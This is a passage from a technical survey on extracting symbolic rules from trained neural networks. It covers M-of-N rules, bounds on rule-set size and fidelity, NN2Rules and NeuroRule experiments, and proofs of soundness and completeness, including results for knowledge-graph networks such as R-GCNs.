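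For on-or-off inputs and rules without negation, the template for "M of N" has a weight $p$ on each of the N chosen links, zero on all others and a threshold of $(M - \tfrac{1}{2})\,p$. The sum with M inputs on is then half a weight above the threshold, and with one fewer it is half a weight below. When M equals N, this is the pattern that KBANN uses to turn a conjunctive rule into a unit, so the method amounts to running that translation backwards. The value of $p$ that brings the template closest to the real weights $w_j$ and threshold $\theta$ is

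$$p^* = \frac{\sum_{j \text{ kept}} w_j + (M - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\theta}{N + (M - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

For the seven-link unit, with its weights averaged to 6.1 and 1.1, the nearest template is "2 of {A, C, F}" with $p^* = 6.6$. Alexander and Mozer measure the mismatch by extraction error, the squared distance between the template and the weights as a percentage of the squared length of the weights. Here it is 2.8%, although the rule is exact on every input. The next nearest template, "3 of {A, C, F}", has an extraction error of 4.7%. That rule misses every input with exactly two heavy links on, 48 of the 128 combinations, so its fidelity is only 62.5%. A small extraction error therefore does not guarantee high fidelity, and a user should still compare the rule's answers with the network's.

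A unit with ten inputs has 393,660 possible M-of-N rules, and one with twenty has more than 46 billion. Alexander proved that if inputs are coded as −1 and 1, only one template needs checking for each choice of M and N, because the N heaviest links always give the best match. The sign of the threshold rules out about half of the remaining choices, which leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for twenty.

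Their promoter rule was 6.6 percentage points less accurate than the network on held-out examples, so dropping light links doesn't always improve the answers. On other data there was little or no loss. In predicting the party of US House members from their votes, the rules were right on 96.2% of training examples and 95.9% of test examples, compared with 97.3% and 95.7% for the networks. In diagnosing breast tumours, the rules were right on 95.2% of test examples and the networks on 95.8%. The difference may depend on how much the light links contribute to the network's output. A DNA network has 228 inputs, most of which a short rule must ignore, while the voting and tumour data have far fewer attributes.

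Alexander and Mozer expect MofN to give more accurate results than templates but to require much more computation. They also question whether MofN's weighted rules are fully symbolic. Their example, from the 1991 promoter set, is a rule with seven groups of letters, each with its own weight. The 1993 paper has a very similar rule with only four groups and almost the same weights.

### Making the weights equal during training

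Setiono (2000), in *Extracting M-of-N rules from trained neural networks*, avoids having to group weights after training. He codes each input as −1 or 1 and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which maps large positive numbers close to 1 and large negative ones close to −1, to the weight of every link from an input to a hidden unit. If all the resulting weights are exactly 1 or −1, the unit's weighted sum depends only on how many inputs match the sign of their link. Each additional match raises the sum by 2, so any threshold amounts to a minimum number of matches, and the unit is therefore an M-of-N rule.

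Hayashi, Setiono and Yoshida (2000), in *Learning M-of-N Concepts for Medical Diagnosis Using Neural Networks*, applied the method to disorders of the liver and bile ducts. Diagnosis seemed a natural use, since a doctor may suspect an illness when a patient has, say, at least two of four symptoms. Hayashi et al. describe the weights as having magnitudes "near one", while Setiono's summary gives them as equal to one. The difference can matter when a unit has many links.

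If the threshold lies halfway between two possible sums, the margin is 1, and rounding the weights to 1 or −1 can't change the answer as long as the rounding errors total less than 1. A weight of 3 before squeezing becomes 0.995, so 200 such links are safe. A weight of 1.5 becomes 0.905, and eleven such links could cause an error. The function hardly changes weights near zero, so a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.29. Neither keeping that link at full strength nor dropping it would reproduce the unit exactly, so the method depends on training or pruning to leave few such links.

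## Choosing how large a rule set to accept

Rules that reproduce a network perfectly are often too numerous to read, so whoever extracts them must decide how much disagreement with the network to accept in return for a shorter set. The size of the set needed for a given fidelity depends mostly on the form of the rules and on which kind of error is acceptable, and theorists have worked it out for simple cases.

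### What exact rules cost

One M-of-N rule, "at least 6 of 11", exactly describes a unit that has eleven equal positive weights and switches on when more than half of its inputs are on. The smallest exact set of conjunctive rules for the same unit has 462, one for each way of choosing six inputs from eleven. A rule that covers a combination with exactly six inputs on can't require any other input to be on. It must also require all six, because if it required only five, it would still hold after the sixth went off and the unit switched off. The rule therefore covers no other combination with exactly six inputs on, so each of the 462 combinations needs its own rule.

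With 21 inputs, the single rule "at least 11 of 21" replaces 352,716 conjunctive rules. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit the general result to the logician Quine. They add that this kind of unit, called majority, is the worst case among monotone functions, in which switching an input on can never switch the answer off.

### What a fixed error saves

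Allowing a small error rate greatly reduces the number of rules needed. In *Approximation by DNF*, O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007) proved that for any fixed error rate, $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ conjunctive rules can approximate majority on $n$ inputs, whereas an exact set needs nearly $2^n$. A DNF (disjunctive normal form) is a set of conjunctive rules that holds when at least one of them does. They also proved that no smaller set is possible, apart from the constant in the exponent.

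Yang and Tan (2020), in *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form*, explain how to build such a set. Each rule requires $w$ inputs, picked at random, to be on, and there are about $0.69 \times 2^w$ rules. If a share $p$ of the unit's inputs is on, the chance that at least one rule holds is roughly

$$1 - 2^{-(2p)^w}$$

At $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ this is an even chance. The exponent $w$ magnifies any departure of $p$ from one half. With $w = 20$, the rules accept about 99% of the time when 55% of the inputs are on, and about 8% of the time when 45% are.

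A unit with 101 inputs needs about $2 \times 10^{29}$ exact conjunctive rules. Averaging the formula over all input combinations gives an error rate of about 27% for 710 random rules with $w = 10$, and about 17% for 727,000 rules with $w = 20$. The larger set is far smaller than the exact one, but it is still too many rules to read, and it reaches only 83% fidelity on a unit that "at least 51 of 101" describes perfectly. Random rules still do better than ignoring most of the inputs and describing the rest exactly. Describing a majority of just 21 of the 101 inputs takes 352,716 exact rules, which agree with the unit only about 65% of the time.

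Chaining rules through intermediate conclusions also helps. *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (2009) proves that adding one layer lowers the exponent from the order of $\sqrt{n}$ to the order of $\sqrt[4]{n}$. For 10,000 inputs, those roots are 100 and 10. Unit-by-unit methods already produce chained rules, so they can benefit from this if the reader can understand the intermediate terms.

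### Forbidding one kind of error

The random rules for majority make errors of both kinds. In *On DNF approximators for monotone Boolean functions*, Blais, Håstad and colleagues (2013) studied rule sets that err only by omission and found that most of the reduction in size disappears. For majority with at most 10% error, such a set needs at least $2^{n - O(\sqrt{n}\log n)}$ rules, which is not far from the exact number. They also showed that every monotone function has an omission-only approximation with $2^{n - \Omega(\sqrt{n})}$ rules, which is some reduction, but the exponent is still close to $n$.

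A rough count for the unit with 101 inputs shows why. A rule that never errs by commission must require at least 51 inputs to be on, so it holds for at most one combination in $2^{51}$. To match the 17% error rate of the 727,000 random rules, a set would have to cover a third of all combinations, which takes at least 750 trillion rules. The actual number is far higher, because most of the combinations a rule covers are not typical of those the unit accepts. About half of the 50 inputs that a rule leaves open will usually be on, so most of the combinations it covers have around 76 inputs on, while a typical accepted combination has fewer than 60.

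Allowing only errors of commission, by contrast, can require few extra rules. A network, unlike a single unit, can compute parity, which accepts when an odd number of inputs is on. Representing the parity of 20 inputs exactly takes 524,288 conjunctive rules. Yang and Tan describe a shortcut that takes 1,024 rules by splitting the inputs into two groups of ten and accepting if either group has an odd number on. It never misses an odd total, because one group must then be odd. It wrongly accepts only when both groups are odd, which happens for a quarter of all input combinations. Blais and Tan proved that a generalisation of this shortcut, which also errs only by commission, is close to the best possible even when both kinds of error are allowed.

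Blais and colleagues also found that a standard simplification can increase the number of rules needed for an approximation. The subset search never requires a positively weighted input to be off, which loses nothing for exact rules. But they constructed monotone functions that can be approximated with about $n$ rules if some contain these seemingly backward conditions, and that need about $n^2$ rules otherwise. Many monotone functions can't be computed by a single unit, so this result may seldom matter when extracting rules unit by unit. It is a reason to allow such conditions when fitting rules to a whole network.

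### How many links an approximation must keep

M-of-N and weighted rules avoid the explosion in the number of rules, but a rule with 228 antecedents is hardly readable either. How many inputs a rule can ignore depends on each input's influence, which is the share of all input combinations on which flipping that input alone changes the answer.

In the eleven-link unit from earlier sections (three large links of 6.1, eight light ones of 1.1 or −1.1, threshold 10.9), each large input has an influence of 49% and each light one 2.3%. A light link has about a fifth of a large link's weight but only a twentieth of its influence. The influences of all eleven inputs add up to a total influence of 1.66, which means that on a random combination, an average of 1.66 inputs could each reverse the answer alone.

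Diakonikolas and Servedio (2018), in *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions*, proved that for any unit and any error rate $\epsilon$, there is a unit that disagrees with it on at most a share $\epsilon$ of inputs and uses at most

$$\text{Inf}^2 \cdot \text{poly}(1/\epsilon)$$

of its inputs. Here Inf is the total influence and poly stands for some fixed power. The number of inputs in the original unit does not appear. A unit with a million inputs and a total influence of 2 can therefore be approximated with a number of links that would be the same if it had a billion.

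Their proof keeps every input with high influence. There can't be many of these, because the squares of the influences in a single unit add up to at most 1. For example, at most 100 inputs can have an influence of 10% or more. They then draw a random sample from the remaining inputs, favouring heavier weights, and scale up its total to estimate the total for all the remaining inputs. The estimate is good enough unless the unit's sum is close to its threshold, which rarely happens when no remaining weight dominates. By contrast, MofN discards every light link when a group fails its tests.

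The formula shows how the count grows, but its bound is too large to use. The proof raises $1/\epsilon$ to powers in the hundreds, so at 10% error the bound exceeds $10^{500}$ links.

The lower bounds are more useful in practice. The majority function has a total influence of about $0.8\sqrt{n}$, close to the highest possible for a unit, and any good approximation must keep a fixed share of its inputs. Servedio proved that a rule using fewer than half of them is wrong more than a fifth of the time when $n$ is large. The best rule on a subset is the majority of that subset. If it keeps a share $q$ of a large number of inputs, its error rate is approximately $\arccos(\sqrt{q})/\pi$. Keeping half of the inputs gives 25% error. Reducing the error to 10% requires keeping about 90% of the inputs, and reducing it to 5% requires about 98%.

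The unit with one heavy link of weight 1 and 401 light links of weight 0.05 behaves in much the same way. Keeping 100 of the light links reduces the error rate only from 16% to 15.5%, keeping 200 reduces it to about 13%, and keeping 300 to about 10%. Keeping about half of the light links therefore adds 200 antecedents to the rule and improves fidelity by about three percentage points. When a unit has a long tail of similar links, it is usually better either to drop them all and report the error, or to keep them all in a single M-of-N or weighted condition.

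Diakonikolas and Servedio give a second example, in which the total influence is small but the tail still matters. The unit can switch on only when a few heavy inputs are all on, and a majority vote of many light inputs then decides the output. With five heavy inputs and about a million light ones, the light inputs matter for only one in 32 combinations of the heavy inputs. But a rule with an error rate below 0.1% would have to keep nearly all the light inputs. High fidelity can therefore require a very large rule even when a short one is right most of the time.

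For a whole network, low total influence doesn't guarantee a short rule set. O’Donnell and Wimmer constructed a monotone function whose total influence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Any set of conjunctive rules that matches this function to within 1% must have at least $2^{\Omega(n/\log n)}$ rules.

### Rounding the weights

Rounding weights reduces fidelity much less than dropping inputs does. To match some units exactly, a rule needs whole-number weights of the order of $2^{n \log n}$. But Servedio proved that for a fixed error rate, weights no larger than a constant times $\sqrt{n}$ are enough for any unit. The constant grows very fast as the permitted error shrinks. Diakonikolas and Servedio later proved a bound that grows much more slowly as the error shrinks, but it has a higher power of $n$.

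A weighted rule can therefore usually be turned into a points system without much loss. The unit with 401 light links already works this way, with 20 points for the heavy input and 1 for each light one. MofN produced a promoter rule with weights of 4.0, 1.5 and −1.5 and a required total above 10. Doubling these numbers gives 8, 3 and −3 points and a required total above 20. A biologist could then score a sequence by hand, but would still find it hard to see at a glance what the rule accepts.

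### Why real inputs change the prices

All of these results assume that every input is independently on or off with equal probability. The one about whole-number weights also holds for some other distributions, including independent inputs that are on more or less than half the time, but not for all. Diakonikolas and Servedio describe a unit whose answers on a set of $n + 1$ input patterns determine its answer on every other pattern. If only those patterns occur, equally often, a rule with an error rate below $1/(n+1)$ must be right on all of them. It then matches the unit on every pattern and needs exponentially large weights.

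Real data can also allow a much smaller rule set. If most combinations of input values never occur, most rules in an exact set never apply, and a user can delete them without changing any answer in practice. How many rules can be deleted has to be measured on the data.

### Exact lists and shortened ones

The experiments in *NN2Rules* compare exact and shortened rule lists for the same networks. Each network had two hidden layers, with six and three ReLUs, units that output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The method finds conditions under which every unit reduces to a weighted sum, then determines which of these conditions lead the network to accept. In one of the paper's examples, a network classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe by colour and size. Both hidden units output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and 0 for any other, and the output unit accepts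 if their sum is at least 1. The method converts this network into two rules, "red and medium" and "red and big".

The four data sets concern income above $50,000, contraceptive use, nursery admission and whether a car is acceptable. The full list of rules for acceptance is exact, and the shortened list keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

| Data set | Rules, full list | Rules, shortened list | Fidelity, shortened list | Fidelity where the network is wrong | Fidelity of a decision tree |
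|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 95.1% |

Deleting 96% of the rules lowered fidelity by less than one point on the income data, while deleting 10% lowered it by more than five points on the car data. This is probably because the car and nursery data contain every possible combination of features exactly once, so no test example repeats a training example. In the income data, many people share the same combination, so a rule that no training example satisfies will rarely affect the test results.

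Every rule in the shortened lists is exact, so the lists can err only by omission. Their low fidelity on the network's mistakes therefore comes entirely from cases that the network wrongly accepts and the list rejects, which are the cases an auditor would want to find. The percentages correspond to 17 of 32 mistakes for the nursery data and 7 of 13 for the cars, so they are imprecise, but they are still a reason not to delete rules just because they were never used on the training data.

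The full lists are long partly because of the method. Every rule must mention the first feature, then the second, and so on, without skipping any. If size came before colour and every red tomato were ripe, the method would need three rules, one for each size, instead of the single condition "red". But this ordering makes it quick to combine the rules of different units. For the income data, the full list is seven times as long as a list with one rule for each of the 1,793 distinct positive training examples. For the nursery data, it is much shorter than such a list, which would have 6,663 rules.

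### Trees learned from the network's answers

The trees in the last column come from a simple version of the black-box method TREPAN. A tree splits the data at every branch, so few examples reach the lower branches, which makes it hard to choose good tests there. TREPAN can address this by generating more inputs and using the network to label them. The version in *NN2Rules* used only the original training inputs, so its figures may understate what TREPAN can do. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the trees, so readers can't tell from the table which method provides more fidelity for the same length.

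Training a tree on the network's answers instead of the correct labels increased its agreement with the network most where the network was least accurate. On the contraceptive-use data, the network was right only 64.7% of the time. A tree trained on the correct labels agreed with it on 82.0% of test cases, while a tree trained on the network's answers agreed on 93.6%. On the other three data sets, the difference was at most two percentage points. If a network is nearly always right, a tree that learns the task well will agree with it even when trained on the correct labels.

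### Making brevity a goal

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve rule sets instead of reading them off the network's weights. They start with 100 rule sets, then recombine and alter them over 200 generations, favouring those that agree most often with the network. A second version also favours sets with fewer conditions. They tested both versions on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. To study unfamiliar patients as well, they trained each network only on cases in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range and held back the extreme ones.

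With agreement as the only goal, the rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the data. Adding brevity as a second goal reduced the averages to between 1.5 and 14 conditions and changed accuracy on ordinary test cases by at most 2.3 percentage points in either direction. Without the brevity goal, evolution evidently produced many conditions that had little effect.

The published tables give accuracy rather than fidelity, although the rules were evolved to agree with the network. For the network trained on the middle 80% of the breast cancer data, the two measures are the same on ordinary test cases, because the network made no mistakes on them. The rules' fidelity there is 94.7%, both with an average of 39 conditions and with an average of 1.5. Each set ends with a default answer for cases that no other rule covers, so some of that 94.7% comes from the default alone.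 The default could account for most of it if one diagnosis is much more common than the other among the ordinary test cases.

Elsewhere, accuracy is a poor guide to fidelity. On the diabetes data with the same split, the network was right 74.9% of the time and the short rule sets 72.4%, so fidelity could be anywhere from 47% to 97.5%. On the extreme breast cancer cases, the short rule sets were right 92.5% of the time and the network only 75.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues count this as a success, which it is if the rules are meant to replace the network. But the rules' fidelity on these cases is at most 83.4%, and as a description of the network they would hide many of its failures.

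A third experiment shows how much the choice of inputs matters when the search limits the number of conditions. Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rules on randomly generated inputs, as someone without the original data would have to. On ordinary test cases, these rules were up to 7.5 points less accurate than rules evolved on real inputs. The researchers attribute this to the rules having to imitate the network in regions where it had seen little data and was often wrong.

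### What a count of rules leaves out

Counting rules and antecedents is quick and objective, but it measures length, which depends on the form of the rules. "At least 6 of 11" counts as one rule with 11 antecedents, while the equivalent conjunctive set has 462 rules and 2,772 antecedents. Most people would surely prefer the single rule, but few would find it 462 times as easy to understand. A count also leaves out the weights that a reader has to add up in most of MofN's promoter rules.

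NeuroRule's counts have a similar problem. One condition may compare a power of one feature with a multiple of another. Several rules can also apply to the same case. Each rule then adds a number to the total for its answer, and the answer with the highest total is chosen, so a reader who understands each rule may still not know which answer the set will produce.

How many rules a person has to read also depends on the task. Someone asking why the network rejected a particular loan application needs only the rules that apply to that applicant, so a list of 12,802 short rules might work well, but an auditor looking for bad rules has to read all of them.

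Kodavanti and colleagues support their use of condition counts by citing an evaluation by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) of how well people can interpret explanations, and Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of short-term memory. They did not ask doctors to use the evolved rules, and the experiments in *NN2Rules* involved no readers either. Both papers show how short the rules became, but it is an assumption that readers would understand them correspondingly better.

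A direct test is to give a few intended readers the rules and some unseen cases, ask them what the network will answer, and record how often they are right and how long they take. Suppose a long rule set has 99% fidelity but people apply it correctly only 80% of the time, while a short one has 95% fidelity and people apply it correctly 98% of the time. If the rules' errors and the readers' errors are independent and there are two possible answers, readers will predict the network's answer correctly 79% of the time with the long set and 93% with the short one, even though the short set is less faithful.

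### Plotting both errors against size

Most extraction methods, including ECLAIRE and the methods for image networks, have a setting that controls size, such as a limit on the number of rules, the depth of a tree or the number of training examples that a rule must cover. Running the method at several settings gives a series of rule sets, and plotting omissions and commissions separately against size shows how each additional rule changes them. The eleven-link unit, which accepts 1,000 of its 2,048 input combinations, gives the following points for conjunctive rules.

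| Rules | What they require | Omissions | Commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three large inputs | 744 | 0 |
| 3 | Any two large inputs | 3 | 27 |
| 13 | As for 1 rule, or two large inputs and one of 4 separate pairs of light conditions | 219 | 0 |
| 37 | As for 1 rule, or two large inputs and one of 12 pairs of light conditions | 51 | 0 |
| 85 | As for 1 rule, or two large inputs and any of the 28 pairs of light conditions | 3 | 0 |
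| 88 | As for 85 rules, or one large input and all eight light conditions | 0 | 0 |

(The 12 pairs come from dividing the eight light conditions, meaning supporting inputs on or opposing inputs off, into two groups of four and taking every pair within a group.)

If both kinds of error count equally, the set of three rules is better than the larger sets of 13 and 37, with 30 errors against 219 for the set of 13 and 51 for the set of 37. The set of 37 is better than the set of three once a commission counts about 1.8 times as much as an omission. If a commission counts ten times as much, the errors of the three-rule set are equivalent to 273 omissions, and even the set of 13 is better. An inspector who cares only about omissions has no reason to read 85 rules, because the three-rule set misses the same number of cases.

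For a real network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect inputs from actual use that played no part in training or extraction, and divide them into two parts. Each part should include enough accepted cases to measure the omission rate, which means about 300 for an upper limit of 1%.
2. Extract rule sets of several sizes, in more than one form if possible. For the unit in the table, three M-of-N rules would make no errors at all.
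3. Run every set on the first part and plot the number of omissions and commissions per 1,000 inputs. The omission and commission rates have different denominators, so they can't simply be added together. If the purpose is an audit, plot the cases that the network gets wrong separately.
4. Decide what each kind of error would cost in use, multiply, and choose the smallest set whose total cost is acceptable.
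5. Measure the chosen set again on the second part. The best of several sets usually looks slightly better than it is on the inputs used to choose it.

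## Proving that rules say neither too much nor too little

Even perfect fidelity on a test sample doesn't show what happens on other inputs. Certainty requires a guarantee that covers every possible input, and there are two of these. A rule set is sound if it makes no errors of commission on any input, and complete if it makes no errors of omission on any input. Proving either one means showing that a search for a counterexample must fail. If $R(x)$ is the rules' answer on input $x$ and $N(x)$ is the network's,

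$$\text{sound: no } x \text{ has } R(x)=\text{yes},\ N(x)=\text{no} \qquad \text{complete: no } x \text{ has } R(x)=\text{no},\ N(x)=\text{yes}$$

A single counterexample disproves the claim.

### The price of certainty on one unit

For a single unit with on-or-off inputs, one weighted sum is enough to check whether a conjunctive rule is sound, meaning that it is never wrong when it applies. The inputs in the rule take the values it requires, and every other input takes its worst-case value, which is off if its weight is positive and on if its weight is negative. If the sum still exceeds the threshold, the rule is sound.

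The eleven-link unit has a threshold of 10.9, three large links of weight 6.1, five light links of 1.1 and three of −1.1. The rule "all 3 large" passes the check because, even with all three negative links active, the sum is 18.3 − 3.3 = 15.0, which is above the threshold. The rule "2 of the 3 large" fails because the sum can fall to 12.2 − 3.3 = 8.9, which is below it, and the input that produces this sum is a counterexample.

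Completeness is harder to check, even for one unit. Checking it means finding the highest sum the unit can reach when no rule applies. With many rules, choosing which inputs to switch off so that every rule fails and the sum drops least is the minimum hitting set problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. A single short rule is easy to check. "1 of the 3 large" fails to apply only when all three large inputs are off, and the sum is then at most 5.5, so the unit never accepts an input that this rule rejects.

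Each guarantee is expensive if the rule has to stay short. The unit accepts 1,000 of its 2,048 input combinations.

| Rule | Omissions | Commissions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 large | 744 | 0 | Sound |
| 2 of the 3 large | 3 | 27 | Neither |
| 1 of the 3 large | 0 | 792 | Complete |

The rule with no guarantee has by far the fewest errors. Someone who needs guarantees can do better by using a sound rule set and a complete one together. The network accepts every input that the sound set accepts and rejects every input that the complete set rejects. Inputs that the complete set accepts but the sound set rejects are left undecided. With the two short rules above, that is 1,536 inputs, three quarters of the total.

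Slightly longer rules leave far fewer combinations undecided. A sound set could accept when all 3 large inputs are on, or when 2 of the 3 are on and at least 2 of the 8 light conditions hold (a supporting input on or an opposing input off). A complete set could accept when 2 of the 3 large inputs are on, or when 1 of the 3 and all five supporting inputs are on. The first set misses 3 combinations and the second wrongly accepts 48, so together they leave 51 of the 2,048 combinations undecided.

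### Thrun's validity intervals

Hidden units complicate the check, because the inputs that do most damage at one hidden unit may help at another. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, described a method in the mid-1990s that analyses the network as a whole and also works with graded signals. It tests a rule by assuming that the rule is wrong and looking for a contradiction:

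1. Give every unit an interval that must contain its output. The rule's if-part sets the intervals of the inputs, and a unit with no restriction gets the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Give the output unit the interval that corresponds to the opposite of the rule's conclusion.
3. Work forwards. Use the intervals in one layer to compute the lowest and highest output that each unit in the next layer could have, and narrow that unit's interval accordingly.
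4. Work backwards. Remove values from the earlier layer's intervals that would force a unit in the next layer outside its own interval.
5. Repeat both passes until the intervals stop shrinking or a contradiction appears.

A contradiction proves the rule, because it means that no input can satisfy the rule's conditions and get the opposite answer. Linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a weighted sum under constraints, finds the lowest and highest values. It works here because a unit's output always rises with its weighted sum, so a range of outputs corresponds to a range of weighted sums.

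Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two hidden units with weighted sums of $10x - 5$ and $5 - 10x$. Their outputs always add up to 1, so an output unit that accepts when the total exceeds 0.9 accepts every input. A proof by contradiction starts by assuming that the total is at most 0.9. The first forward pass bounds each hidden output between 0.007 and 0.993. These bounds allow a total as low as 0.013, so there is no contradiction yet.

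In the backward pass, neither hidden output can exceed 0.893, because the other one contributes at least 0.007. This limits $x$ to values between 0.288 and 0.712. Within that range each hidden output is at least 0.107, so neither can exceed 0.793. Each further round lowers the limit by 0.1. In the fifth round the limit is 0.493, which requires $x$ to be below 0.5 for one hidden unit and above 0.5 for the other. No such $x$ exists, so the network accepts every input.

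Every rule the method proves is true, but it can fail to prove some true rules because it analyses each layer of weights separately and passes on an interval for each unit, without recording which values can occur together. Thrun calls the resulting refinement overly careful. If the intervals stop shrinking without a contradiction, the rule may be true or false.

Thrun used the check to build rules as well as to test them. He trained a small network on 8,192 examples to compute the position of a five-jointed robot arm's tip. He wanted rules for which joint angles are safe, meaning the tip doesn't hit the table. He started from a random set of angles, which is a rule covering a single point, and widened the range of each angle in small steps as long as the analysis could still prove the rule. One starting point led to the rule that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5 degrees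 and the third at most 27.3 degrees. That rule alone covers 17.1% of all configurations.

The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the configurations, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 61.6% and the first 10,000 84.4%. Every rule is certain, but the remaining 15.6% of configurations are still undecided. Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half, which doesn't fit these figures. Rules that start near the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations have little room to grow, and because the boundary is curved, no finite number of box-shaped rules can fill the space completely.

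### Regular networks

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, proved that their method is sound and complete for what they call regular networks, in which the links from the hidden units to any one output are all positive or all negative. In the simplest case, each input also affects the output in only one direction, so each input value counts either for or against a yes.

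The method then ranks combinations of input values. One combination ranks above another if it has all the other's favourable values and at least one more. If the network accepts a combination, it must accept everything ranked above it, and if it rejects one, it must reject everything ranked below. Every individual unit behaves this way. One query can therefore settle many combinations. On the eleven-link unit, an accepted combination of two large inputs and two light conditions settles 128 of the 2,048 combinations. The lowest-ranking accepted combinations become the rules. This unit has 88 such rules, the same set that an unlimited subset search would find.

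Many trained networks aren't regular, because one hidden unit supports an output while another opposes it. Garcez and colleagues split such networks into regular subnetworks, extract rules from each and combine the rules in a way that preserves soundness. Their earlier report, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks: a new approach* (1998), adds that this step meant giving up completeness.

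A sound method of combining rules can miss cases when hidden units send graded signals. In the earlier example, two hidden units with outputs of 0.88 leave the seven-link unit from 1991 just short of its threshold. If the rules for the hidden units guarantee only that each output is at least 0.88, a sound method can't conclude that the seven-link unit switches on. Yet on most inputs the hidden outputs might be 0.99, which is enough to switch it on. The network would then accept those inputs, but no extracted rule would cover them.

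Mayer-Eichberger (2006), in *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks*, objected that the full guarantee depends on the structure of the weights and disappears for arbitrary networks. His method aims to be sound and complete for any pattern of signs, but only if every unit is strictly on or off. It finds the smallest groups of inputs that switch each unit on and the smallest groups that keep it off, and simplifies these pieces before combining them. Simplification makes the rules easier to read. In his example network, querying all eight inputs gives six three-condition rules for one output, while three two-condition rules are equivalent.

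### Networks that predict missing facts

Much of the recent work on sound rules concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Ann works with Ben". These databases are usually incomplete, and a network can learn to predict the missing facts. A rule might be "if $x$ works with $y$ and $y$ works with $z$, then $x$ has met $z$". A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible database, the network predicts every fact that the rule derives.

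Neural-LP is an influential system for learning such rules. It gives a weight to each chain of relations, adds up the weights of all the chains in the database that support a conclusion, and predicts the conclusion if the total exceeds a threshold. Its extraction procedure outputs every rule whose own weight exceeds a second threshold. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) showed that the extracted rules can be both unsound and incomplete.

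Setting the extraction threshold at least as high as the prediction threshold makes every extracted rule sound, provided that no weight is negative. If the extraction threshold is lower, the procedure can produce a rule that is too weak to trigger a prediction by itself.

The incompleteness comes from small contributions that add up. Suppose the rule about colleagues has a weight of 0.5 and the prediction threshold is 0.75. If Ann and Dan have one colleague in common, the total is 0.5 and the model predicts nothing. If they have two, the total is 1.0 and the model predicts that they have met. Standard rules of this type can require a shared colleague, but they can't require two different ones. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that no set of such rules can match this model. Any set that derives the conclusion from two shared colleagues would also derive it if the two were the same person,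 which the model would not.

They also measured how many of the model's predictions the sound rules miss. The rules often derived less than 3% of the predicted facts on benchmarks drawn from two large collections of general facts, and typically between 5% and 30% on benchmarks about relations between English words.

Tena Cucala and colleagues then changed the model to use only the strongest chain instead of adding up all of them. With this change, the same extraction procedure gives rules that are sound and complete. On these benchmarks, the changed model predicted missing facts about as well as the original, so adding up weak evidence helped little.

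### Rules that extra facts can overturn

*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) studies R-GCNs, a popular type of network that adds up, for each item in a database, signals from the items linked to it. Weights in an R-GCN can be negative, so adding a fact can cancel a prediction. The rules considered in the paper have no negation, so adding facts never stops a rule from applying.

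This suggests a way to build counterexamples, starting with the smallest database in which the rule applies. If a pattern of extra facts lowers the score of the rule's conclusion, copies of that pattern can be added until the score falls below the threshold. If each copy lowers the score by 0.01 and the margin is 5, 501 copies are enough. In an ordinary unit, the omitted links have a fixed maximum total, but an R-GCN can apply the same light link to any number of neighbours, so the total has no limit.

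Morris and colleagues found such a pattern for every output of every R-GCN they trained in the standard way, so none of these networks has a sound rule of the type the researchers studied. One network was right on 99.66% of test cases, on data where most answers followed from rules as simple as "if $x$ has relation R to $y$, then $x$ has relation S to $y$".

Morris and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that high accuracy shows that a model has learned the underlying rules. The result is limited, though, because soundness covers every conceivable database, including ones where an item has thousands of unusual neighbours, so a rule could be right on every database that anyone will ever use and still be unsound. A rule with an extra condition, such as "and $x$ has no other links", might also be sound, but the study excludes negation. They list relaxed definitions of soundness as future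 work, and an auditor would probably find these more useful.

They also tried two changes to the training. One sets every negative weight to zero, so that new facts can never cancel a prediction. The other repeatedly sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, until more than a chosen share of the outputs have this property. They tested both on data they generated partly from simple rules and partly from rules with an exception ("if R, unless S, then T").

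| Training | Accuracy | Simple rules in the data that are sound for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 0% |
| Small weights removed, target above 0% of outputs | 79.5% | 0% |
| Small weights removed, target above 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| Small weights removed, target above 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| All negative weights removed | 66.9% | 52% |

The network became less accurate as more of its rules became sound, at least partly because a network without negative weights can't learn exceptions. When the data followed only simple rules, removing negative weights usually raised accuracy, for example from 92.2% to 97.5% on one dataset. Accuracy also rose on all three standard benchmarks, although Morris and colleagues warn that they had little data for choosing the prediction threshold on these. The trade-off therefore depends on whether the task has exceptions, and comparing accuracy with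 and without negative weights would show how much they matter.

*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends this work to networks that score each candidate fact with a separate function. It reports that removing negative weights either lowers performance slightly or raises it, and that many sound rules can then be extracted.

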